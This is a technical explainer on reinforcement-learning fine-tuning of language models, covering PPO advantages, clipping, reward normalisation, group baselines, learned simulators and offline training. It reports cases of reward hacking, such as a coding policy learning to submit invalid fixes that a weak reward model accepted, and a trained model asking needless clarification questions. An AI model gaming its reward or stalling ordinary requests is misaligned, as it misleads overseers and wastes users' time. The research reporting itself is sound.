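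$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up these errors from token $t$ onwards, with decreasing weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In language-model training it is almost always 1 because, as Lambert explains, the score applies to the whole output and there is no good reason to discount its early tokens. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much to rely on the value model.

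| Token | Reward after penalty | Value before the token | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Restart" | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| "router" | −0.1 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| End marker | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

With $\lambda=0$, each token's advantage is its own $\delta_t$. "Router" gets −0.5, mostly because the value model's prediction fell from 1.7 to 1.3 after that token. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the total reward from that token onwards minus the prediction, and "router" gets 0.1 because the reply still scored well in the end. Raising $\lambda$ makes the advantages less sensitive to errors in the value model but noisier, because they depend more on which tokens the policy happened to sample next. A common setting is 0.95.

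The value model then trains on the same replies. At $\lambda=1$, its target for the start of this reply is 1.5, so a squared-error loss raises its prediction from 1.0 toward 1.5.

### The clipped update

PPO now raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the rest. Sampling replies is slow, so it often makes several updates on one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the replies. For each token, the *probability ratio* measures the change:

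$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch, whose probabilities the code stored earlier. It isn't the reference model. The log-ratio of 5 measures drift since training began, whereas $\rho_t$ measures drift since the current batch. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

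where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.5 and earlier updates have brought its ratio to 1.3. The unclipped term is $1.3\times0.5=0.65$ and the clipped term is $1.2\times0.5=0.60$. PPO takes the smaller, 0.60. If the advantage is −0.5, the terms are −0.65 and −0.60, so PPO takes the unclipped −0.65.

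| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Raises its probability |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | Lowers its probability |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |

In the first row, the token was good and its probability has already risen by 30%. A further rise leaves the objective at 0.60, so the token's gradient is zero. In the third row, the token was bad but has become more likely, perhaps because of an update to another token. Clipping there would remove the gradient that corrects the mistake. The minimum therefore removes a token's gradient only after its probability has moved far enough in the right direction. Updates to other tokens can still push the ratio past 1.2.

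Clipping restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, and growing by a factor of 1.2 per batch, it would need about 22 batches to reach 50%. A token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Two training methods from 2025 change the clipping. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. CISPO clips the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight, so every token keeps some gradient.

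At the first update on each batch, the probability ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch is 1 for every token. A run with one update per batch therefore never clips and relies on the KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common. The open Tülu 3 models were trained with four at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but with one at 405 billion to keep training stable. DAPO used 16 updates per batch.

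Large systems have another source of drift, because they generate replies with one program and train the policy with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities. Many public training libraries multiply each token's loss by the ratio of the training program's probability to the generating program's, capped at a constant such as 2. According to Lambert, many leading labs also quietly use *score centring*, a 2026 method. The mismatch creates a pull on the policy that is the same whichever token the policy sampled, and score centring removes that pull.

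After the last update, the firm discards the batch, draws new tickets and starts again with the improved policy.

### How the source of the reward changes the run

A reward model fitted to pairs learns only the difference in score between two outputs for the same input. Adding 3 to every score for one ticket and nothing to the scores for another changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the optimal policy. It can still change PPO's updates, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* for training that starts from the same value model.

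Suppose the reward model adds 3 to every score for the router ticket. The example reply now has a penalised reward of 4.5 and an advantage of 3.5. A poor reply that scored −1 before the increase and had the same penalty should have an advantage of −2.5. The extra 3 raises this to 0.5, so PPO makes the poor reply more likely. The problem lasts until the value model learns to predict the higher scores for this ticket.

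A reward offset that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, at least until clipping takes effect. This is the same reason that subtracting a baseline is safe. The probabilities of all replies to a prompt must sum to one, so raising every reply's reward by the same amount has no effect on the average update. The offset does add noise to individual updates, and this noise can be severe when each batch holds only one reply per ticket.

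Wu and colleagues avoid the value model by sampling two replies per prompt and weighting the update by the difference in their scores. On a dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred their method's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. The method also updates whole replies instead of single tokens, so the result doesn't show how much the offsets hurt PPO.

An outcome model's scores have a meaningful zero, so when two tickets get very different scores, the gap reflects how hard the tickets are, which a value model can learn from the text. The choice between probabilities and log-odds still changes how strongly a given $\beta$ restrains the policy. For example, a plain reply with a 50% chance of success and a log-ratio of zero scores 0 in log-odds and 0.5 in probabilities. The example reply scores higher in log-odds, at 1.5, but lower in probabilities, at $0.88-0.5=0.38$.

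With a reward like Self-Rewarding PPO's, the score and the penalty are both log-ratios, so they have the same unit. But the score tends to grow with the length of the reply, so the value model has to predict a wider range of rewards.

Developers use several kinds of normalisation, and they fix different problems:

- **Subtracting one constant from every score.** Huang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average. This gives the value model a convenient starting point but leaves the offsets between prompts in place.

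- **Dividing rewards by their standard deviation.** If the developer divides the scores by 4 before subtracting the penalty, the effect on the trade-off is the same as quadrupling $\beta$. Dividing the penalised rewards leaves the trade-off as it was.

- **Standardising advantages across the batch.** Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the size of the updates steady when the overall scale of the reward changes. It can't remove offsets between prompts, and large offsets inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences that matter.

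- **Subtracting a baseline for each prompt.** Suppose two replies to one ticket score 3 and 1, and two replies to another score −1 and −3. The batch mean is 0, so before the value model has learned anything, both replies to the first ticket look good and both replies to the second look bad. Subtracting each ticket's own mean gives 1 and −1 for both tickets.

Most systems cap the number of tokens in a reply, and a reply that hits the cap has no end marker. The reward model has never learned to score unfinished text, so its scores for these replies are unpredictable. Huang and colleagues instead gave every such reply a fixed score of −1.

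Giving unfinished replies a fixed score works only if finished replies score higher. A score of −1 is low enough if the reward model returns probabilities, which are never negative. If it returns log-odds, a reply with a 5% chance of success scores −2.9, so on a hard ticket the policy could gain by never finishing. The summarisation work had a milder version of this risk, as two of the sample summaries from its SFT model scored −3.4 and −4.0 under the largest reward model. The safest choice is a penalty below the lowest score the reward model gives to finished replies.

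A penalty per token, like the one Meta's advertising team subtracted, discourages padding more directly. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token reply loses 1.0, half the example reply's score. The developer should therefore compare the penalty with the difference in scores between good and bad replies, because if it is too large, the policy may learn to write short, useless replies.

### Settings from two published runs

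Zhang and colleagues give a full set of PPO settings for Self-Rewarding PPO, which derives its reward from demonstrations. Huang and colleagues used a reward model fitted to human preference labels, but most of their settings concern PPO itself.

| Setting | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts collected before updating | 1,024 | 512 |
| Rollouts per update | 128 | 512 |
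| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 1 and 0.95 | 1 and 0.95 |
| Policy learning rate | $1\times10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Value model learning rate | $9\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Value model starts as | SFT model | Reward model |
| Value model warm-up | 35 buffers | None listed |
| Length of training | 2 or 3 passes over the prompts | 1,000,000 rollouts, about 8.6 passes |

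The runs use the same clip range and $\lambda$, but their policy learning rates differ by a factor of at least 60. In the first run, the value model's learning rate is also 180 to 900 times the policy's. When the policy changes slowly, the value model has more time to adjust to each change.

The *warm-up* trains only the value model and keeps the policy fixed. It lasts 35 buffers, or 35,840 rollouts, which is more than half a pass over a set of 64,000 prompts. This takes a lot of compute, but the value model starts from an SFT model that has never been trained to predict rewards. Without the warm-up, its first estimates would be almost random, and the first policy updates would be based on them. Self-Rewarding PPO has no fitted reward model from which to initialize the value model instead.

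Starting the value model as a copy of the reward model also has a drawback. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model to give a meaningful score only at the end marker, and found that its outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative, ranging from about −7 to zero in one example. A value model that begins by predicting −5 for the router reply would give it an advantage of 6.5 instead of 0.5. They still recommend the copy, citing earlier work in which it improved the first updates and reduced drift. A short warm-up would probably help here too.

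Several smaller details mattered in the reproduction:

- **Turn off dropout.** Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same token gets a different probability each time. The ratios then differ from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

- **Use different tokens for ending and padding.** Training code ignores the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. If the end marker doubles as filler, the code ignores that as well, and SFT never teaches the model to stop.

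- **Shorten long inputs at a paragraph break.** A hard cut can stop mid-sentence and give the policy a post that trails off.

- **Check what reward normalisation does to length.** Dividing rewards by their standard deviation produced shorter summaries, which the GPT-3.5 judge liked less. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well.

With these details, Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every stage and every model size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The PPO summaries were longer than the SFT summaries, but they also won more often at every length.

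### Dropping the value model

With several replies to each prompt, the average of their rewards can replace the value model's prediction. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the router ticket, with penalised rewards of 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each of the $G$ replies with the average of the others, while GRPO uses the whole group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s_r$:

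$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

The best reply's advantage is $1.5-0.83=0.67$ under RLOO and $0.5/0.354=1.41$ under GRPO. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so "router" gets as much credit as "Restart". GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, and the rewards in its formula are then the raw scores. With two replies, RLOO's advantages are the score difference and its negative, so its first update is identical to that of the pairwise method of Wu and colleagues.

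Both methods remove offsets between prompts exactly, without learning anything, so they suit a pairwise reward model well. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which amplifies any noise in a learned reward. If four answers are all correct, a program that checks answers gives them equal rewards, so their advantages are all zero. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, and scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, leaves out the division.

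The usual version of GRPO also averages the loss within each reply before averaging across replies. Each token in a bad 1,000-token reply is therefore penalized a tenth as much as each token in a bad 100-token reply, which is one reason long, bad replies persist. DAPO avoids this by averaging over all the tokens in the batch.

Recent training of reasoning models has mostly dropped the value model but kept PPO's clipped objective. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes that objective as the basis of modern pipelines and GRPO as the newer variant. The simpler methods don't seem to lose much performance. *CATPO* (2026), which proposes a tree-based alternative, cites work in which RLOO-style baselines match or beat GRPO. It also cites VAPO, a 2025 method that keeps the value model to assign credit more precisely. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*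 (2026) cites evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning that group averages usually can't replace a value model when credit has to be spread over time.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with four methods that differed only in how they estimated advantages, and tested it on six benchmarks. The reward was based on whether the final answer was correct.

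| Method | Source of the baseline | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Other replies to the same prompt | 49.93% |
| GRPO | Whole group of replies | 50.22% |
| VC-PPO | Ordinary value model, trained in advance | 50.39% |
| GenAC | Value model that reasons in text first | 51.90% |

The ordinary value model made training more efficient early on, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end. One reason is that these models are hard to train well. Shan and colleagues fitted value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to the same fixed policy, ten times each. The larger ones were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply with the random seed. The ordinary value model identified the best of eight possible next segments of a solution 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

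GenAC's value model writes out its reasoning and then scores the policy's chance of success from 0 to 10. Its input includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the chance of success depends on which policy will finish the solution. The value model picked the best of the eight segments 33% of the time. GPT-5, prompted with the same information, had a squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the much smaller model trained for the task.

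GenAC's gain in accuracy is modest. Two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, account for more than 80% of its lead over GRPO, and GRPO did better on AIME 2025. The difference between GenAC and the other methods persisted across repeated runs, so the gain is probably real, but each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

A value model's mistakes are less dangerous than a reward model's. Shan and colleagues argue that the policy can't gain by exploiting value estimates, because they act only as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged on average. This is exactly true only at $\lambda=1$, because at lower $\lambda$ errors in the value model bias the advantages, as "router" showed at $\lambda=0$.

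For short support replies, RLOO looks like a sensible first choice because it needs less memory and sampling eight replies to a ticket takes little compute. A value model is more likely to be worth the extra memory when outputs are long and contain both good and bad decisions, or when the developer can sample only one rollout per prompt. With 1,024 rollouts per batch, PPO can cover 1,024 different tickets, while a group method that samples 16 replies per ticket covers 64.

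### Curves to watch

| Curve | What failure looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from the reward model | Flat from the start | Scores too close together, or a learning rate that is too low |
| Score beside an independent measure of quality | The score rises while quality falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| KL divergence from the reference model | A steep climb with no levelling off | $\beta$ too small for the scale of the reward |
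| Probability ratios before the first update | Values other than 1 | Dropout left on, or two programs that disagree |
| Clip fraction, the share of tokens outside the clip range | A large share of the batch | Updates too big, or too many per batch |
| Value loss | Stays high, or jumps | Value model too slow, or rewards on shifting scales |
| Reply length and share of unfinished replies | Drifts to the cap, or collapses to a few words | Length bias, or a badly sized length penalty |
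| Spread of scores within a prompt | Shrinks to almost nothing | The policy keeps writing the same reply |

A clip fraction of zero is normal with one update per batch. With several updates, it means the policy is barely moving, as expected at the very low learning rates of Self-Rewarding PPO. When the fraction is high, some of the tokens it counts may still be learning, because a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction keeps its gradient.

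The summarisation runs show why the reward curve isn't enough to judge a policy. Huang and colleagues trained four 1-billion-parameter policies with different random seeds, and in two of them the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, yet both had a higher penalised reward than the other two. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had started to leave out the spaces between words, which would have been obvious from reading a few samples.

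The reward model probably caused much of the problem. At this size, it agreed with GPT-3.5 about which of two summaries was better only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The 2.8-billion-parameter reward model agreed 73% of the time.

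## What simulated rollouts supply and where they mislead

The support firm's archive records what its agents wrote and how each ticket ended, but not what the new policy will write. PPO therefore has to sample replies from the policy for the reward model to score. When a task has several steps, something also has to respond to those replies.

Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$, $a_t$ what the policy does next, and $o_{t+1}$ what comes back. The probability of a whole rollout is

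$$\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The developer already has the first factor, which is the policy. The second describes the customer, website or machine on the other side.

If the task is a single written answer, the environment returns nothing before the reward model scores the answer. The rollout consists only of sampling that answer, so the developer needs no simulator.

The customer's second message depends on the first reply. If the policy asks which lights are on and the human agent on that ticket never asked, the archive doesn't contain the customer's answer. To generate one, the firm can have another language model play the customer.

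Developers can often run the policy on real tools, websites and robots, but these may be slow, costly or hard to reset. A coding agent needs a separate container with the right software for every project, and a robot can fall over. In these cases, a learned model, often called a *world model*, can predict what the environment does next.

PPO changes only the probabilities of the policy's own outputs and treats the simulator's responses as input. But the reward depends on both the outputs and the responses, so simulator errors can also raise the policy's reward.

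### Learning a simulator from logged steps

The standard method comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on a fixed log without any new interaction. Each log entry is a transition, with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The developer fits a model that predicts the next state and the reward, then picks a state from the log, runs the current policy in the learned model for a few steps, and updates the policy on the result. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) calls such a run a *branched rollout* because it branches off from a real sequence.

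A policy that searches for high reward will also find the model's errors. Suppose ten actions are all worth zero and the model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5, and the policy will choose that action. If the policy could try the action for real, it would get zero and the model could learn from the result, but with a fixed log the error remains.

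Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward wherever the model is unsure of its prediction:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has 1.5 and 0.9. With $\lambda=1$, the penalised rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, so training favours the familiar action. With $\lambda=0.5$, they are 0.95 and 1.05, so it favours the unfamiliar one. The uncertainty penalty allows new behaviour where the simulator seems reliable, whereas the KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model.

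Yu and colleagues estimate $u$ by training several networks on the same log. Each network predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and they use the largest standard deviation as the estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the typical measure as disagreement between the networks, which reflects a lack of data and leaves out real randomness. The difference would matter for the support firm, whose customers are unpredictable however many tickets it has.

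Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised reward in the simulator never overstates the real total. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big[\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a policy's real total reward and $\epsilon_u$ is the uncertainty it accumulates in the simulator. If the policy that produced the log earns 100 and has $\lambda\epsilon_u=3$, the new policy earns at least 94. The practical version loses this guarantee, because its $u$ is an estimate and Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by trial.

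Tests of the method used simulated animals whose logged data came from training them to run forwards. The new tasks were to jump while running and to run at a 30-degree angle, with rewards calculated from formulas.

| Task | Best logged attempt | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 4,017 | −981 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,312 | 2,531 | 19 |

The ant task gives clearer evidence for the penalty than the cheetah task. The six cheetah runs without a penalty varied enormously, and the older method that MOPO builds on averaged 2,971 there without one. That method scored only 14 on the ant task. The penalty made no difference on a more ordinary cheetah benchmark, where the policy could stay closer to the logged data.

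A policy trained in the learned model can also fall short of the behavior in its log. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees, the policy scored 841, well below the best logged attempt of 1,954. On one benchmark for a hopping robot, where half the log came from an expert, imitating the log scored 112 and MOPO scored 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise criticizes MOPO for often failing to recover expert performance that is already in its data. A developer with good demonstrations should therefore compare any simulated training with SFT.

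Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a four-legged robot by combining MOPO's penalty with PPO, which MOPO itself does not use. They wrote the reward by hand, mainly to make the robot match a commanded speed, so only the dynamics model was learned from data. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the learned model but collided with things or failed to walk under the true dynamics. It walked with $\lambda$ at 1 and mostly stood still at 2 or above.

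In another experiment, they trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from a physical robot and ran it successfully on the hardware. The recordings came from an expert controller and contained no falls. Li and colleagues think this made the robot's behavior easier to model, because the model only had to be accurate over a narrow range of movement. It would also make the model predict poorly what happens when the robot trips.

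### How small errors add up

If a simulator is right 98% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, a 5-step rollout has a $0.98^5\approx90\%$ chance of containing no errors, but a 50-step rollout has only a $0.98^{50}\approx36\%$ chance. To keep 90% of 50-step rollouts free of errors, the simulator would need to be about 99.8% accurate per step.

A simulator's errors are rarely independent. After one mistake, the simulator has to continue from a situation that may be impossible, so its next prediction is probably worse. But many errors are harmless. A wrong timestamp seldom changes what an agent should do, and a coding agent can often recover from a slightly wrong error message.

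Branched rollouts reduce the problem by starting late in a task. To practise the end of a 50-step repair, the policy can start from a logged state at step 45 and rely on five simulated steps instead of 50. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recommends starting from many points along each real sequence. MOPO used rollouts of one or five steps on its standard benchmark tasks. Li and colleagues used 100 steps, which is only two seconds of robot movement, with a model they had trained to predict several steps ahead from its own outputs.

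*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that shortening rollouts reduces the error in the total reward, but that in the extreme case the policy ignores the future. A support policy trained on single turns would have little incentive to ask a diagnostic question, because the benefit comes a turn later. A value model can estimate the reward beyond the cut-off, though its own errors then matter more. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to where the dynamics model seems reliable.

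### Simulated users

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used simulated conversations to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work with people over several turns. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a goal that the policy couldn't see. To score a reply, they sampled how the conversation might continue, usually for two more turns, and averaged the scores of the resulting conversations.

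Each conversation's score, computed without fitting a reward model, combined how well the final result matched a reference solution, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The reference solutions came from existing articles, coding problems and maths problems, so part of the reward used task data directly.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model guesses that the user also wants common words removed, and its code is wrong. The trained model first asks what the user wants. That question would get no credit for correctness if it were judged on that turn alone, but it scores well once the simulated user has answered and the code works.

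| Model | Similarity to target document (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| SFT on high-scoring simulated conversations | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| DPO on fresh simulated conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

PPO did best on documents and code, but slightly worse than SFT on maths. These tests also used a simulated user, so they can't show whether the policy had merely adapted to GPT-4o-mini. Better evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The gains therefore held for real users on writing, but people didn't try the model on code or maths.

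The training also made the model ask some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. A simulated user who always answers patiently may encourage this. One participant in the writing study complained of having to repeat information.

The support firm's own reward model would also be less reliable for scoring simulated conversations. In the archive, a message such as "thanks, that fixed it" is good evidence that a ticket was resolved, but in a simulated conversation it is only another model's prediction of what a customer would say. An overly agreeable simulated customer would raise every score. A safer design would give the simulated customer a hidden fault from a real ticket and check whether the conversation ends with the right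 repair.

### Learned websites and software

A simulator for web tasks has to predict pages instead of replies. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one, DreamGym, built by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on logged transitions. Given the task, the history and a few similar logged steps, the model reasons about the agent's action and then writes a short text description of the next page. It also predicts the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. DreamGym generates new tasks too, favouring variations on those the agent completes only some of the time.

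Chen and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this simulator and tested them in the real benchmark environments of WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks), and WebArena-Lite (realistic websites). The table gives success rates averaged over three policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Real transitions used by the policy | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
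| SFT | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| PPO, real environment | 80,000 | 64.1% | 67.0% | 6.3% |
| PPO, simulator only | 0 | 61.2% | 61.3% | 11.8% |
| PPO, simulator then real environment | 5,000 | 67.9% | 67.4% | 12.7% |

On WebShop, training in the simulator worked nearly as well as training in the real environment, without any new interaction. On ALFWorld, it did worse than SFT and caught up only after some interaction with the real environment. The best results came from training in the simulator first and then on 5,000 real transitions, one-sixteenth as many as the purely real runs used.

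The simulator's largest relative gain was on WebArena-Lite, where real training is slow and the sites are hard to reset. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% there, but its results table shows 10.0% to 14.5% for PPO in the simulator. Much of the gain seems to depend on the invented tasks. In a separate test, removing them lowered the success rate from 13.3% to 7.3%, about the same as with training on the real sites. Inventing tasks is much easier in a simulator because each one doesn't need a working website.

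For coding agents, *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates only the resource-intensive steps. When the agent opens or edits a file, a simple program performs the actual operation. When the agent runs code, a language model predicts the output. At the end, a reward model predicts the test report and then whether the fix passes. Sun and colleagues fitted both models to records from real containers. Both models also receive the correct fix, which the agent does not, so the method works only for issues that someone has already solved.

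Sun and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter policy resolved 52.0% of SWE-bench Verified after SFT and 55.0% after reinforcement learning in the simulator with a variant of GRPO. Their 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 25.6% to 30.0%. These scores come from real tests, so the gains held outside the simulator. The gains are modest, however, and the team didn't run the same reinforcement learning with real containers for comparison.

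The gains are more surprising because both the simulator and the reward model were imperfect. An existing agent resolved 68.4% of issues with real outputs, but only 60.2% with outputs from the larger of two simulators and 55.2% with outputs from the smaller one. Sun and colleagues used the smaller simulator for reinforcement learning. The smaller reward model was right about 75% of the time. They also tried a weaker reward model that judged fixes without reasoning first, and the policy soon learned to submit short, invalid fixes that this reward model accepted.

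*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared simulated training with and without detailed instructions to the simulator. The simulator was a 397-billion-parameter language model trained on records of real environments, and the agents learned to use software tools such as databases and file systems. Without the instructions, simulated training changed the success rate from 32.4% to 31.5% on one real benchmark and from 21.5% to 24.6% on another. With them, the rates rose to 36.1% and 33.8%. The instructions described the hidden contents of the environment and the requirements for success, and told the simulator to add difficulties such as errors and incomplete results. Both cases used the same simulator, so plausible responses alone were not enough to produce the larger gains.

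For web search, the same researchers had the simulator invent worlds, each with a database of made-up facts. The database supplied the correct answers, so training needed no fitted reward model. A simulator that imitated the real web could teach the agent false facts about real things, and an agent that already knew an answer could skip the search. After training in the invented worlds, the agent's score on real searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same number of steps.

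The simulator is poor at reproducing real search results, scoring only 37.8 out of 100 for accuracy. That matters less in a fictional world, where the results only have to be consistent with each other. But the agent learned some habits from the simulator. Its designers made the search summaries leave out key details, and the agent went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 4. With the live search engine, where summaries often held the answer, the number of pages fell to 1.5. Opening more pages may have helped on this benchmark, which asks for large tables of facts, but it would waste time on simple questions.

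### Learned simulators for robots

Robot simulators often predict video, which can look convincing while breaking the laws of physics. *WoVR* (2026) describes false successes of this kind, where the video shows the robot completing a task that its movements would not complete in reality. *Sword* (2026) reports that small changes, such as different lighting or a shifted object, can trigger such errors.

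*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared policies trained in several learned simulators. Its rewards came from a learned visual scorer, a general vision-language model, or the similarity between the final image and a picture of the goal. On a bottle-adjusting task, policies trained in several of the learned simulators succeeded 63% to 71% of the time. On the two tasks compared, SFT reached 44% and 55%, and training in the benchmark's own physics simulator reached 87% and 79%. These figures are biased somewhat upward because they use each policy's best result during training.

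On a physical robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the learned simulators completed 25% and 30% of the task's stages on average, compared with 10% after SFT. The improvement carried over from simulation, but the robot still failed most of the task. *WoVR+* (2026), a later version of WoVR, still lists long, multi-stage tasks as a weakness of existing methods.

Improving the policy can also make a fixed simulator less accurate. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that such a simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. It describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that retrains the simulator on the updated policy's rollouts. WoVR also refits its simulator as the policy changes. Refitting makes the simulator more reliable, but the training data is no longer static.

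### Training without rollouts

A developer can avoid simulators by training only on logged outputs. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, A-LoL. It scores each logged reply with a classifier and discards those that score below what the reference model would usually get for that input. It then trains on the rest, giving more weight to the better ones.

For a logged reply $y$ to input $x$, the update is

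$$\big(R(x,y)-V(x)\big)\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\right)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $R$ is the classifier's score and $V$ is the reference model's expected score. Suppose the reference model averages 0.6 on a ticket. A logged reply that scores 0.9 has an advantage of 0.3, and one that scores 0.4 is left out. Without the first two factors, the update would be ordinary SFT. Estimating $V$ does take some samples from the reference model, but the policy never has to generate anything during training.

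In the main experiment, Baheti and colleagues used a dialogue dataset and a reward model fitted to human preference labels. A-LoL discarded about a third of the replies and reached an average reward of 57.3, compared with 51.9 for SFT, 58.6 for DPO and 48.0 for PPO. This is weak evidence against rollouts, because PPO scored below SFT, which suggests the run was probably a poor one. PPO's replies were also less than half as long as SFT's.

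A second experiment is closer to training on task data. The policy learned to write Reddit replies, and the reward was the sum of five scores, including a prediction of how people would respond. The policy reached a reward of 3.14 out of 5 when trained on replies that users had downvoted, almost the same as the 3.15 it reached when trained on popular replies. A-LoL had discarded 48% of the unpopular replies and 36% of the popular ones. The experiment used the same five scores for the training reward and the test result, so it doesn't show that people would like the replies.

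Training without rollouts avoids the compute needed for sampling and removes the simulator's errors. It also means the classifier scores only the kind of text it was trained on. The support firm could also replace the classifier's score with the real "resolved" label, which would leave no reward model for the policy to exploit.

But the policy can then learn only from replies that someone has written. If no agent ever found the best way to explain a repair, the policy gets no reward for finding it. The log also contains none of the policy's own mistakes, such as invented order numbers. Simulation can help a policy do better than its log. With a learned simulator, MOPO's jumping cheetah scored more than twice as high as the best attempt in its log. None of the compared methods without a learned simulator matched that best attempt.

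### Checking a simulator

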